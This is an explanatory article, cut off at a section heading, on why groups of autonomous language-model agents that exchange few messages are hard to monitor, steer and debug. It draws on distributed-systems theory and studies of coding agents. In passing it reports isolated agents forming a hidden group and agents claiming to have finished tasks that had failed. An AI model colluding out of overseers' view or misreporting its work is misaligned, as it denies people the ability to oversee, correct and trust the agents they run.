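# Why groups of autonomous AI agents that communicate little are hard to steer and debug

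## Autonomous agents, groups and the channels between them

An AI agent is a program that chooses and carries out its own actions towards a goal. Most current agents have a language model at their core, and many can work for hours without help. Companies and researchers increasingly run several at once on the same software or research question, with each agent seeing only its own task and exchanging few messages with the rest. Such groups can do a great deal of work, but they are hard to watch and redirect while they run, and hard to repair afterwards. Much of the difficulty comes from the agents sharing so little information.

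A language model by itself only turns text into more text. To make an agent, engineers wrap the model in software that runs a loop. The model receives a task and a list of tools, and writes a request to use one, for example to open a file or run a test. The software carries out the request and adds the result to the text, which the model reads before writing its next request. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls this surrounding software a "harness". The harness also holds the agent's memory and limits what the agent may do. Definitions of "agent" differ in detail, but according to the *2025 AI Agent Index* they tend to stress autonomy, the pursuit of goals and the ability to finish long, complex tasks.

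A *transcript* is the record of one agent's inputs, reasoning, actions and outputs. Anthropic's engineering article *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the agent stops. For example, a transcript can end with the agent confirming a flight booking when the airline's database holds no reservation. The article also uses "trace" to mean transcript, but for groups it helps to reserve *trace* for the combined record of the whole group's run. Assembling a trace can be difficult even for the company that supplies the model, because Anthropic, for one, has no reliable way to tell which of its customers' requests belong to the same agent session.

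A *group* is several agents running at the same time whose actions can affect one another, whether or not they exchange messages. Two agents that edit the same program form a group even if neither has any information about the other and nobody planned it. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that work on the same software for different developers, each with its own request. Groups range in size from two agents to the 16 that worked on a single compiler in Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* and the 10,000 in one mathematics run.

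An *orchestrator* is an agent or program that hands out tasks to other agents and collects their results. The "user" who instructs an agent is therefore often another agent, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* points out. A *shared store* is anything that several agents can read and write, such as a set of files, a task board, or a code repository, which holds a project's files and the history of changes to them. An agent's *local view* is everything it has seen and done. Messages, reports and shared files add to that view only the information they contain.

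### Four arrangements

In full isolation, agents exchange no messages and each works on its own copy of the files. Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel*, part of the manual for the company's coding agent Claude Code, describes how to give every session a separate copy of a project so that parallel sessions never edit the same files. While they run, isolated agents can learn nothing about one another, including whether the others exist. They affect one another later, when someone combines their work. (Isolation can also break down: in 2026 isolated agents at OpenAI, another AI company, formed a hidden group.)

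Mediratta and colleagues measured how isolation affects coding agents whose tasks need coordination. They wrote 155 pairs of tasks and gave each task in a pair to a separate agent, with both agents starting from identical copies of a repository. They then merged the two sets of changes, trying three methods, and ran the tests for both tasks. For comparison, they gave both tasks to a single agent at once. They ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 85 of the pairs. When the tasks called for incompatible edits to the same code, a single agent satisfied both requests 62% of the time, while two isolated agents did so 16% of the time. When the tasks only had to agree on an interface, meaning the form in which one piece of code passes data to another, success fell from 86% with one agent to 57% with two. The researchers chose the pairs because they need coordination, so these figures don't measure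 how often such tasks arise in ordinary work.

Agents that communicate only through a shared store must read it to learn what others have written. Course slides from UT Austin give a simple example in which an agent, before starting a task, tries to create a folder with the task's name. Only one attempt can succeed, so an agent whose attempt fails picks another task. It can infer from the folder that another agent has taken the task, but not how that agent plans to do it. The slides also warn that separate working copies do not remove dependencies between the tasks themselves.

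Files also show what an agent did but not why. In a variant of their experiment, Mediratta and colleagues let the second agent start from the files that the first had left, and joint success on the conflicting tasks rose from 16% to 54%. Adding the history of the first agent's edits made overwriting more common, from 15% of hand-offs to 30%. The transcripts suggest that this happened because agents often compared the earlier edits with their own request, took them for failed attempts at it, and replaced them.

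An orchestrator can also be the only point of contact. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK* sets out exactly what passes in each direction. A worker agent normally starts with a fresh conversation. It gets general project instructions and its tools, but the only thing the orchestrator itself passes on is a written prompt. The files the worker reads and the dead ends it explores stay in its own transcript, and only its final message goes back. If workers have no other channel, one of them can learn about another only what the orchestrator puts in a prompt. (Claude Code can also let named workers message each other, so this is a choice of design.)

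When agents communicate little, each one relies heavily on its prompt. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes an early failure in which the orchestrator gave its workers an instruction as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One worker looked into the 2021 car chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. None of them could have noticed this because none could see the others' searches.

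Agents have the most channels when they can message each other freely within a small group. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes a lead agent that starts several teammates, each with a mailbox, and any teammate can write to any other by name. The team can also share a list that marks each task as pending, in progress or completed. Teammates can ask each other questions, but they don't receive the lead's conversation history. The task list can also be out of date, because teammates sometimes fail to mark finished tasks as completed.

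The manual suggests starting with three to five teammates. Such groups stay small because the number of messages grows much faster than the number of agents. An agent must send a separate message to each recipient, so if each of *n* agents sends one update to all the others, the group produces *n*(*n* − 1) messages: 20 for five agents, 240 for sixteen, and almost 100 million for ten thousand. Each message takes up space in the text that its recipient has to read.

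Even with a channel, useful information may not get through. Sifakis (2026) observes in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* that current protocols for connecting agents don't specify what agents should communicate or why. Mediratta and colleagues' pairs mostly discussed the right piece of code, but about a third of their messages went unread, and recipients saw only 21–23% of messages before making their first edit. Giving agents a message channel raised success on the conflicting tasks from 16% to 20%, and the best variant reached 32%, about half the single agent's rate.

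### Autonomy without silence, and silence without autonomy

Autonomy and sparse communication often occur together, but they are separate properties. An agent is autonomous to the degree that it takes individual steps without approval from the people in charge. Communication is *sparse* when agents tell one another little compared with what each of them learns and does.

Agents in a Claude Code team can communicate a lot and still have little autonomy. Teammates can message each other freely, but when one needs permission for an action, the request appears in the lead's window and waits for the human user. Anthropic does not let another agent approve it for the user. A developer can create the opposite case by starting several isolated sessions and switching off the permission prompts. Each agent then acts without approval and hears nothing from the others. Many people work somewhere between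 these two cases. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which reports on a study by Anthropic, new users of Claude Code approve every step in advance in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users grant more freedom.

The distinction matters because fixing one problem does little to fix the other. A person who approves every edit one agent makes may not know that a second agent depends on the file, and frequent messages among agents don't give that person any control over what the agents do.

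### Why people build such groups

Speed is the most obvious reason to run agents in parallel. Independent tasks run in parallel take only as long as the slowest one, so jobs of 20, 30 and 40 minutes finish in 40 minutes instead of 90. Anthropic's research system cut the time for complex questions by up to 90% by running several workers at once and letting each worker use several tools at once.

Another reason is the context window, the limit on how much text a model can take in at one time. In that 2025 system, the orchestrator had to save its plan separately because the software would cut off any conversation longer than 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Windows have since grown, and Claude Opus 4.8 had a million-token window in Mediratta and colleagues' tests. Delegation still saves room because a worker can read dozens of files and return only a short summary to the orchestrator.

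Splitting a task among agents can greatly reduce the amount of text they process, but it doesn't always reduce the cost. A model processes its whole conversation again at every step, so doubling the length of a task more than doubles the reading. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens. One agent that takes 60 steps reads 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 60), or 1.83 million tokens. Three agents that take 20 steps each read 3 × 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20), or 630,000. This is the best case for splitting, because it ignores price discounts and duplicated reading. Providers charge much less for text that a model has recently processed (Mediratta and colleagues count it at a tenth of the normal rate), and separate agents often read the same files twice. In their tests on conflicting tasks, a single agent was cheaper than a pair, whether or not the pair communicated. Two isolated Opus agents used 1.17 times the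 single agent's price-weighted tokens, pairs that exchanged messages used 1.42 times as many as the single agent, and the most successful variant used 2.23 times as many.

People also run several agents on the same problem, hoping one will solve it. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If *p* is 50%, the chance of at least one success in three attempts is 87.5%. The real gain is smaller because agents built on the same model probably share some blind spots, and a person or program still has to identify the successful attempt. When every agent must succeed because each supplies a needed part, each added agent lowers the chance of overall success. In Anthropic's example, each attempt succeeds 75% of the time, so three attempts all succeed only about 42% of the time.

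Repeated attempts at a problem are most useful when the agents do not communicate. Once an investigation has explored one theory, later work tends to be biased towards it, so an early message can lead a whole group to pursue the same theory. Messages can also distract agents, as excessive updates did in early versions of Anthropic's research system. These problems, along with the effort of reading messages, are the main reasons designers deliberately keep communication sparse. In other groups it is sparse by accident, because the developers who started the agents did not know of each other.

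### Observing, steering and debugging

Suppose that three coding agents share the repository of an online shop. Agent A maintains the code that saves each order to a file. Agent B is writing a program that produces a monthly sales report, and agent C is writing one that issues refunds. Both programs read the order file, which stores prices in dollars, so a mug appears as 12.50. To avoid rounding errors, A starts saving prices in whole cents, as 1250, updates its own tests and moves on without telling the others. B and C checked the format an hour ago and have no reason to check again. Their tests still pass because they use sample files in the old format. The three agents edited different files, so their work merges without a conflict.

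Errors of this kind are common. Mediratta and colleagues examined Claude Opus 4.8's failures on tasks that needed a shared interface. In 53% of them, the code merged cleanly but failed because the two halves used different names, ways of calling a function or data formats.

*Observing* the group means finding out what the agents are doing and what state their work is in. A's transcript shows a sensible fix for rounding errors, and B's and C's transcripts show correct code for the file as they last saw it. The fault is the mismatch between them, which someone can find only by comparing A's change with what B and C assume. How soon that can happen depends on how the agents are arranged. If they worked on isolated copies, there would be nothing to notice until the merge. An orchestrator would find out early only if A's final message mentioned the new format. With free messaging, A could warn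 the others if it realized that they read the file.

*Steering* means changing what the group does while it is running. Whoever notices the mismatch has to choose dollars or cents and tell all three agents before they build more on the wrong assumption. A correction that reaches only some of the agents can be as bad as none. If the person tells A to go back to dollars while B, which has just discovered the cents, is converting its own code to match, the two end up disagreeing again, with A using dollars and B using cents.

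*Debugging* means tracing a failure back to its cause and repairing it. The first visible sign may be that B's report shows sales a hundred times too high. An agent told to fix the report might simply divide by 100. The report would then look right, but C would go on issuing refunds a hundred times too large, and the step that caused the error would remain unread in A's transcript. Restoring A's old code would not repair the file, which by then holds some orders in dollars and some in cents. An entry of 1250 could be a $12.50 mug or a $1,250 laptop.

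## Why no one sees the whole group at once

Suppose the owner of the online shop wants to know how the project stands at three o'clock. The full answer is the group's *global state*, which is the state of every agent and shared store, plus any messages in transit, at one moment. No agent has it, because each has only its local view. The owner can't easily collect it either, because questioning three agents takes time, and A may change the order file after it answers but before C does.

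Computer scientists ran into this problem decades ago in distributed systems, where computers share no memory and coordinate by sending messages. Many of the limits they proved depend on what information can reach each participant, so better models don't remove them.

### What puts two events in order

It seems natural to order events by the clock, but clocks on different machines disagree slightly. Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, therefore defined "happened before" without using clocks. The relation, written *a* → *b*, follows from three rules:

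1. If *a* and *b* are steps of the same agent and *a* comes first, then *a* → *b*.
2. If *a* is the sending of a message and *b* is its receipt, then *a* → *b*.
3. If *a* → *b* and *b* → *c*, then *a* → *c*.

Nothing else puts events in order. When neither *a* → *b* nor *b* → *a* holds, the two events are *concurrent*, even if one took place an hour after the other. Lamport explains that *a* → *b* means *a* could have affected *b*, so neither of two concurrent events could have affected the other.

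In the shop, A's switch from dollars to cents is concurrent with B's next edit to the sales report, because no information about the switch has reached B. If A then reports the switch to an orchestrator, which mentions it in a prompt to C, the third rule implies that the switch happened before everything C does after reading the prompt, even though A and C never exchanged a message. The switch is still concurrent with B's work.

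### Counting the possible states

An observer who has all the transcripts can choose a stopping point in each, such as after step 5 for agent A and after step 7 for agent B. A set of stopping points, one per agent, is a *cut*. A cut is *consistent* if, for every event it includes, it also includes everything that happened before that event. For example, if a consistent cut includes the receipt of a message, it also includes the sending. Consistent cuts are the ones whose local states could all have held at the same moment.

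Suppose A and B take 10 steps each and never communicate. Each can have completed anywhere from 0 to 10 steps, so there are 11 × 11 = 121 cuts, all of them consistent.

Now suppose A sends a message at its 5th step and B receives it at its 6th. B can't have completed 6 or more steps while A has completed 4 or fewer, which rules out 5 × 5 = 25 cuts and leaves 96. If B replies at its 7th step and A receives the reply at its 8th, that rules out another 3 × 7 = 21 cuts and leaves 75. Each message brings the observer's list closer to the 21 global states that the run actually passed through, one at the start and one after each of the 20 steps (if no two steps coincided).

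The number of possible orderings of events grows much faster. Two agents that take 10 steps each and exchange no messages have 20!/(10! × 10!) = 184,756 possible orderings, and the single message from A to B reduces these to 124,130. Three agents that take 10 steps each and exchange no messages have 30!/(10!)³, or about 5.55 × 10¹². An observer therefore has more orderings to consider when agents send fewer messages, and 10 steps is a very short run for a current agent.

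Often this does no harm. If the agents don't affect one another, all 5.55 trillion orderings produce the same files and results. The observer can then read each transcript separately and find the cause of a fault in A's work in A's transcript, which is an advantage of isolation. Problems arise when agents exchange few messages but still affect one another, as A and B do through the order file. If B tests its report on the live file, the result depends on whether the test ran before or after A's change, and a trace that doesn't link the two events can't show which came first.

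### What timestamps add

With perfectly accurate timestamps, an observer could put all the steps in one order and reduce the 121 cuts to the 21 that occurred. Real clocks have some error, so *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for running agents across many machines, suggests treating a timestamp *t* as an interval from *t* − ε to *t* + ε. If one event's interval ends before another's begins, the first event came earlier. If the intervals overlap, the observer has to work out the order from messages or other recorded links. With an error of 50 milliseconds, timestamps are enough to order two events stamped 200 milliseconds apart, but not two stamped 80 milliseconds apart. A step of a language-model agent usually takes seconds, so ordinary synchronized clocks can order most steps.

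However, the order of events doesn't show whether one influenced another. If agent A changed the format at 14:00 and agent B edited its report at 14:05, the timestamps don't show whether B had information about the change.

*Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) gives an example in which a log sorted by time would mislead. One agent tests a patch (a proposed change to a program), another checks its security, and a third, the Committer, decides whether to merge it. The testing agent reports a pass, then finds a failure and sends a correction, which is still in transit when the Committer merges the patch. A log sorted by sending time puts the failure before the merge, which makes it look as if the Committer ignored the failure. The Committer had correctly applied its rule to everything it had received, so anyone who changed the Committer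 to fix the problem would be repairing the wrong part.

Engineers can attach counters to messages to track which events could have influenced which others. In Lamport's version, each agent keeps one number. It raises the number at every step and, when it receives a message, moves it past the number in the message. If *a* → *b*, then *a* has the lower number. But a lower number doesn't prove that *a* → *b*, because the two events may be concurrent. A *vector clock* removes this ambiguity by keeping a separate count, for each agent, of the steps that could have influenced the current event.

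Bollig's system sends vector clocks with every message, along with some recorded values the receiving agent may need for its decision. In one test, going from 2 agents to 32 increased this extra data from 1.1 to 17.0 kilobytes per message. The added computing time stayed below a thousandth of a second per event, far less than a call to a language model takes.

Even a vector clock shows only that one event could have influenced another. B may receive a message about the new format and ignore it, so someone has to read what B did next to find out whether the message had any effect.

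### Taking a snapshot while the group runs

If an observer wants the group's current state instead of its history, reading the agents' states one after another can produce a combined record that is impossible. *Distributed Snapshots* (Chandy and Lamport, 1985) shows this with two processes that pass a single token back and forth over a channel between them. The token could be the sole right to publish the shop's website. If the observer records the first process while it holds the token, and records the channel just after that process sends it, the record contains two tokens. If the observer records the channel before the first process sends the token, and records that process afterwards, the record contains none.

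Their algorithm avoids this without stopping the work. It assumes that every channel delivers all messages intact, in the order sent and after a finite delay, though the delay can be of any length. It also assumes that each process can record its own state and the messages it sends and receives. The algorithm uses a special message called a *marker*, which has no effect on the work itself. Applied to agents, it runs as follows:

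1. One agent starts by recording its own state. It then sends a marker along each of its outgoing channels before sending anything else there.
2. An agent that receives a marker and has not yet recorded its state does so at once. It records the channel that brought the marker as empty, and sends markers along its own outgoing channels before any other message.
3. If an agent receives a marker after recording its state, it records the contents of that channel as the messages that arrived there between the recording and the marker.
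4. An agent finishes its part when it has received a marker along every incoming channel. Someone then collects all the pieces.

This works because each channel delivers messages in the order they were sent. Any message that A sends after recording its state arrives behind A's marker, by which time B has already recorded its own state. The snapshot therefore can't include the receipt of a message without its sending, which makes it a consistent cut.

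Surprisingly, the group may never have been in the recorded state. Chandy and Lamport give a short run in which the snapshot matches none of the states that occurred. They prove that the group could have reached the recorded state from the one in which the algorithm began, and could have gone on from there to the one in which it ended. This is enough to detect *stable* properties, which stay true once they become true. An example is deadlock, where agents wait for one another in a circle and none can continue. If the snapshot contains a deadlock, the group is deadlocked when the algorithm ends. If it contains none, there was no deadlock at the beginning, but one may have formed since. A snapshot is much less use for passing conditions, such as whether B is reading the order file at this moment. (Anyone who wants to restart a whole group from saved states also needs those states to be consistent.)

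The algorithm also requires that each agent either start recording by itself or be reachable through a path of channels from an agent that does. If only A starts recording and no path leads from A to B, B never receives a marker and never records its state.

An observer with its own link to each agent can fill the gap by sending the request directly. A link to A alone would not help, because A has no way to pass the request on. When the agents are completely isolated, the observer doesn't need precise timing, because no messages are in transit between them and any combination of their local states is one of the 121 consistent cuts. The snapshot is easy to take, but it can be consistent even if the agents' work doesn't fit together.

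### Why messages can't guarantee simultaneous action

Once someone has found the mismatch, the agents have to act on it together. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, worked out how much they must know about one another to do so. An agent *knows* a fact, in their main definition, if the fact is true in every possible situation in which the agent would have the same view. This concerns only the information available to the agent, and the agent need not be aware of it. For a group, they distinguish several levels:

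- A group has *distributed knowledge* of a fact if someone who combined all its members' knowledge would know it.
- *Someone knows* it if at least one member does.
- *Everyone knows* it if each member does.
- It is *common knowledge* if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

The shop's fault is at first only distributed knowledge. A can see the new format and B can see code written for the old one, but neither agent can see both. Observing the group well means combining what the agents see so that at least one agent or person knows about such faults.

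Joint action can require far more, as the coordinated attack problem shows. According to *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026), Jim Gray formalized it in 1978, and it was the first distributed systems problem to be proved unsolvable. Two generals are camped on opposite hills. They win if they attack together, but either one loses by attacking alone. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture the messenger. General A proposes an attack at dawn. A won't attack without knowing that the message arrived, so General B sends a confirmation. But B won't attack without knowing that the confirmation arrived, so A has to confirm the confirmation, and so on.

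No number of messages is enough, even if the messenger always gets through. The proof is by induction on the number of messages delivered before the attack. If none are delivered, B doesn't know the plan and can't join in. Now suppose that *k* delivered messages are too few but *k* + 1 are enough. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Under the plan, both generals attack if either does, so the other general must attack even if the last message is lost. Then *k* messages were enough, which contradicts the assumption.

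A has the same difficulty switching to saving prices in cents at the exact moment B and C start reading them as cents. Any order that a program handles during a mismatch produces a wrong report or refund, and no program can tell whether a confirmation it sent arrived.

Halpern and Moses explain the result by showing that the generals can attack only when the attack is common knowledge. If messages can get lost, exchanging them cannot make a fact common knowledge unless it would have become common knowledge without any messages. The same is true if every message arrives but can take arbitrarily long. Even a small, known uncertainty about delivery time prevents common knowledge. If a message takes either no time or exactly ε seconds, each further level of "A knows that B knows" takes another ε seconds, and common knowledge needs infinitely many levels.

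Real systems coordinate all the time because they rarely need perfect simultaneity. Halpern and Moses describe weaker forms of agreement that are possible under different conditions:

| Communication between the agents | What they can guarantee |
|---|---|
| Messages may get lost | No guarantee that if one acts the other ever will. If losses are random, the other acts with high probability |
| Every message arrives, with no limit on delay | If one acts, the others eventually act too |
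| A message reaches everyone within ε seconds of its first arrival | All act within ε seconds of one another |
| Messages arrive within a known time, and clocks differ by at most δ | All act at the same reading of their own clocks, so within δ of one another |

A high probability that a message arrives is often enough. If each message independently has a 10% chance of being lost, and A sends five copies of its plan and then acts, B will miss all five only about once in 100,000 attempts.

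The agents can also change the task so that they only have to act in a set sequence instead of at the same time. If each order states its unit, B and C could first extend their programs to read both formats, then each message A when ready. A switches only after receiving both messages, which are enough to ensure the sequence. If one gets lost, A waits longer than necessary, but no customer gets a wrong refund.

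### How well the theory fits language-model agents

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins et al., 2026) argues that groups of language-model agents share the main features of a distributed system: each agent works from its own local context, several work at once, they coordinate through messages, and any of them can fail.

One study tested the comparison between agent teams and distributed systems on small programming projects. Teams of up to five agents had 20 subtasks, which were either assigned to specific agents or left for the agents to claim. Agents that chose their own work edited the same file at the same time, overwrote teammates' files and started subtasks before the code they depended on existed. These are typical problems of distributed systems, so the result supports the comparison. Teams that chose their own work had a median of 19 failed tests,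 against 4 for teams with assigned work. This doesn't show that sparse communication caused the failures, because the teams that chose their own work sent more messages. They probably failed more tests because no one controlled which agent worked on what, or when.

Many groups communicate mainly through a shared store, where writing a file counts as sending a message and reading that version counts as receiving it. If A saves version 8 of the order code and B reads it, A's save happened before everything B does after the read. An observer with no record of the read misses this link and may think all 121 cuts are possible when only 96 are. A good log would therefore record which version each agent read. Lamport describes a similar gap, in which a person enters a request on one computer and then phones a friend, who enters another request on a second computer. The system has no record of the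 call, so it may order the second request before the first. A developer who copies one agent's output into another agent's prompt creates the same kind of gap.

A shared store lacks some of the guarantees that the snapshot algorithm needs. A later write can replace an earlier one before anyone reads it, and B may not find out that a new version exists. *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* (2026) notes that processor designers have precise rules for when one processor's writes become visible to others and in what order, and that shared agent memory has no formal equivalent. A snapshot of the group must also include the store, saved at a consistent point. If someone copies the store at version 7 but records B's state after B has read version 8, the snapshot shows B having read a change that is missing from the saved store.

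In theory, a shared memory can be much better than messages. Halpern and Moses note that if what processors know depends only on the contents of a common memory, then anything one of them knows is common knowledge. Language-model agents don't normally work this way. Suppose agent B reads an order file once and an hour later still relies on the copy in its transcript. Checking the shared memory before every step would help, but it would take time and fill B's context with mostly unchanged text.

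Other differences come from the agents themselves. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists three: an agent's output is partly random, its messages are ordinary sentences without a fixed format, and their meaning can drift as agents pass them on. Foster's *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) adds that a conventional process runs a program someone wrote beforehand, while an agent works out what to do as it goes.

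Randomness does not weaken the theorems much. Chandy and Lamport's model already allows several possible next steps from the same state, and Halpern and Moses write that their definitions and results extend to random protocols. Randomness does make a snapshot less informative, because an agent can continue from the same transcript in different ways. When agents use ordinary language, a recipient can also misunderstand a message even if the channel delivers every word intact. An agent may also never read a message delivered to its mailbox, as often happened in Mediratta and colleagues' tests, so a language-model agent has to be counted as receiving a message only once it has entered the text the model processes.

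The assumption that each participant can record its own state correctly fits language-model agents worst. When an orchestrator asks an agent how its work is going, the agent writes new text, which may be wrong. Halpern and Moses separate knowledge, which must be true, from belief, which can be false, and a status report is at best evidence of what the agent believes. Mieczkowski and colleagues cite research in which agents reported finishing tasks that had failed. An agent can also lose information. Halpern and Moses describe processors that keep only their current state and so "forget" how they reached it, and an agent is in a similar position after its harness shortens a long transcript to save space.

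It is safer to have the harness copy the full transcript and files without asking the model. That record shows what the agent did, but it can be very long, which is why people ask for summaries. Even an accurate summary can leave out something important. At three o'clock, A could truthfully report that it has fixed the rounding errors and that all its tests pass, without mentioning that prices are now in cents.

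## Why sensible individual decisions can fail together

Each of the shop's three agents made sensible choices, but the choices did not fit together. Groups can fail like this even when every agent has the same goal and acts reasonably on the limited information it has.

### Planning for agents with different views

Researchers study this problem with a mathematical model, the *decentralized partially observable Markov decision process* (Dec-POMDP). "Decentralized" means that each agent chooses its own actions, and "partially observable" that an agent may not see the whole state of the world. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and the agents' actions, not on how the world got there. A Dec-POMDP has seven parts, ⟨*I*, *S*, {*Aᵢ*}, *T*, *R*, {*Ωᵢ*}, *O*⟩:

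- *I* is the set of agents, numbered 1 to *n*.
- *S* is the set of states the world can be in. A state of the shop includes the format of the order file and the code of every program.
- *Aᵢ* is the set of actions open to agent *i*, such as editing a file.
- *T* gives the effects of actions. *T*(*s′* | *s*, *a*₁, …, *aₙ*) is the probability that the world moves from state *s* to state *s′* when the agents take actions *a*₁ to *aₙ*.
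- *R* is the reward. *R*(*s*, *a*₁, …, *aₙ*) is a single number that the whole group shares.
- *Ωᵢ* is the set of observations agent *i* can receive, such as the text of a file or the result of a test.
- *O* links observations to states. *O*(*o*₁, …, *oₙ* | *a*₁, …, *aₙ*, *s′*) is the probability that the agents observe *o*₁ to *oₙ* after those actions lead to *s′*.

A *local policy* gives one agent an action for every sequence of observations it might receive. A *joint policy* is a set of local policies, one for each agent. The planner looks for the joint policy with the highest expected total reward over a fixed number of steps, called the *horizon*. The planner knows the whole model and chooses the joint policy before the run starts, but during the run each agent can use only its own observations. Since all the agents share one reward, any failure in this model comes from divided information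 rather than conflicting goals.

The number of possible policies grows extremely fast with the number of steps. Suppose each of two agents has two possible actions and receives one of two possible observations after each step. Over three steps, an agent may have to act after any of 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 histories, so it has 2⁷ = 128 possible policies, and the pair has 128 × 128 = 16,384 joint policies. Over ten steps, each agent has 1,023 possible histories, and the number of joint policies has 616 digits.

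A single agent also has a huge number of policies, but its planner can condense everything the agent has observed into a *belief*, which assigns a probability to each state, and choose the best action for that belief. This no longer works with two agents, A and B, because A's best action depends on what B will do, which depends on observations A can't see. The planner therefore can't choose A's response to one history without considering B's responses to every history B might have at that point, and B's best responses depend in turn on A's policy.

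Computer scientists classify problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with their size. Problems in the class P can be solved in *polynomial* time, which grows only as a fixed power of the size, such as its square or cube. Problems in PSPACE need only polynomial memory but may take exponential time. For problems in NEXP, a program can check a proposed solution in exponential time, but finding one may take far longer. A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

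Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2000), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that finite-horizon planning is NEXP-complete for any fixed number of agents, two or more. With one agent, it is PSPACE-complete if the agent has a partial view and P-complete if it sees the whole state. Because P and NEXP are known to differ, no polynomial-time method can solve every two-agent problem. The worst cases probably take doubly exponential time, which grows with problem size *n* like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, or about 4 billion steps for *n* = 5 and 18 billion billion for *n* = 6.

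The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a planning problem. The puzzle is to decide whether a given set of tile types can fill a huge square grid without breaking rules about which types may lie next to each other. In the planning problem, the environment picks two squares at random and shows each agent only one of them. Each agent names a tile for its square, and the pair loses a point if the two tiles break a rule or if the agents name different tiles for the same square. Naming a tile is easy, but the agents can be sure of never losing a point only if both follow the same valid tiling of the entire grid, so finding a perfect joint policy means solving the puzzle.

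Bernstein, Givan and colleagues strengthened the result in the 2002 journal version, proving that planning for two agents is just as hard even when their combined observations always reveal the full state. Together, the agents then have all the information they need, as in the shop, where A's and B's views together revealed the mismatch, but dividing that information between them is enough to make planning hard.

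### What free communication would change

If every agent immediately sends each new observation to all the others, they all have the same history, and the planner can treat the group as one agent that performs several actions at once. Pynadath and Tambe (2002) proved in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* that planning is NEXP-complete without communication but only PSPACE-complete when communication is free.

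The free-communication model assumes that sending a message carries no penalty and that every message arrives instantly and correctly, so it immediately becomes common knowledge. It also assumes that agents remember everything they have observed or received. Language-model agents can't count on any of these conditions. Even with free communication, planning for the group is as hard as planning for one agent with a partial view, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for that.

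These are worst-case results, so they don't predict how often agents will fail at everyday tasks. They show that no method is fast on every problem, but the hard problems may be rare, and many ordinary ones have an obvious solution. For example, two agents that have to write two unrelated reports can each write one.

Some kinds of problem are also provably easier. Goldman and Zilberstein (2004), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, studied agents whose actions and observations are independent, so that each agent affects and sees only its own part of the world. If the agents' combined observations also reveal the full state, planning drops from NEXP-complete to NP-complete, so a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. If, in addition, the group has a single goal state and every action costs the same, planning is P-complete. Without this independence, the problem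 stays NEXP-complete even if the group has goal states. Dividing work into independent parts therefore makes planning easier and lets agents safely communicate less.

The theorems also concern the *best* joint policy, though most people would accept a good one. Finding a policy close to the best is equally hard in the worst case, but it may be much easier in practice. Language-model agents rely on habits, instructions and the messages they exchange rather than computing a joint policy, and experiments are needed to show how well that works.

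### When a message is worth sending

Agents in most groups can communicate, but not freely, so designers have to decide which messages are worth sending. Suppose agents X and Y earn 10 if they take different jobs and nothing if they take the same one. If each picked one of the two jobs at random, they would earn 5 on average. A convention that gives job 1 to X and job 2 to Y raises this to 10 without any messages.

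Now suppose that X has a 10% chance of privately discovering that it must do job 2 instead. If X tells Y, then Y can switch to job 1, but a message costs 2. The pair can follow one of three rules:

| Rule for X | Average earnings |
|---|---|
| Never send a message | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.0 |
| Always report which job it will do | 10 − 2 = 8.0 |
| Report only a switch | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (10 − 2) = 9.8 |

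Always reporting is worse than never reporting, even though it prevents every clash, because the pair loses only 1 on average from clashes but 2 from sending a message every time. Reporting only surprises does best because Y, if it knows the rule, can conclude from silence that X is doing job 1, just as if X had sent a message.

More generally, let *r* be the reward, *p* the chance of a surprise and *c* the amount each message subtracts from the reward. On average, an agent gets (1 − *p*)*r* if it stays silent, *r* − *c* if it always reports, and *r* − *pc* if it reports only surprises. Reporting only surprises is better than silence whenever a message subtracts less than the reward it saves (*c* < *r*), and better than always reporting whenever surprises are not certain (*p* < 1).

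Agents in real systems can easily communicate too much. Pynadath and Tambe used their model to examine STEAM, an existing method for deciding when agents should communicate. They found that agents using STEAM tend to send unnecessary messages in a wide range of situations.

However, if agents report only surprises, an agent that has crashed looks the same as one with nothing to report. Suppose X also has a 5% chance of crashing before it does or sends anything. X is silent and working with probability 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, and silent and crashed with probability 0.05. So when Y hears nothing, the chance that X has crashed is 0.05 / 0.905, or about 5.5%, barely above the 5% Y would have assumed anyway. If X always reported, Y could infer the crash from silence at once.

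Whether that justifies regular messages depends on how much each message reduces the pair's earnings. Suppose the pair still earns 10 if Y notices a crash and restarts X, but earns nothing if Y misses the crash. Reporting only surprises then earns 0.95 × 9.8 = 9.31 on average, and constant reporting earns 0.95 × 8 + 0.05 × 10 = 8.10. Constant reporting is better only if each message reduces earnings by less than about 0.58.

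The example also depends on X being able to recognize a surprise that matters to Y. In the shop, A didn't know that B and C relied on prices in dollars, so A might not have mentioned the change under a rule to report only surprises. An agent may be silent because nothing has changed, because it has crashed, or because it doesn't realize that its news matters to anyone else.

### How well pairs of coding agents cooperate

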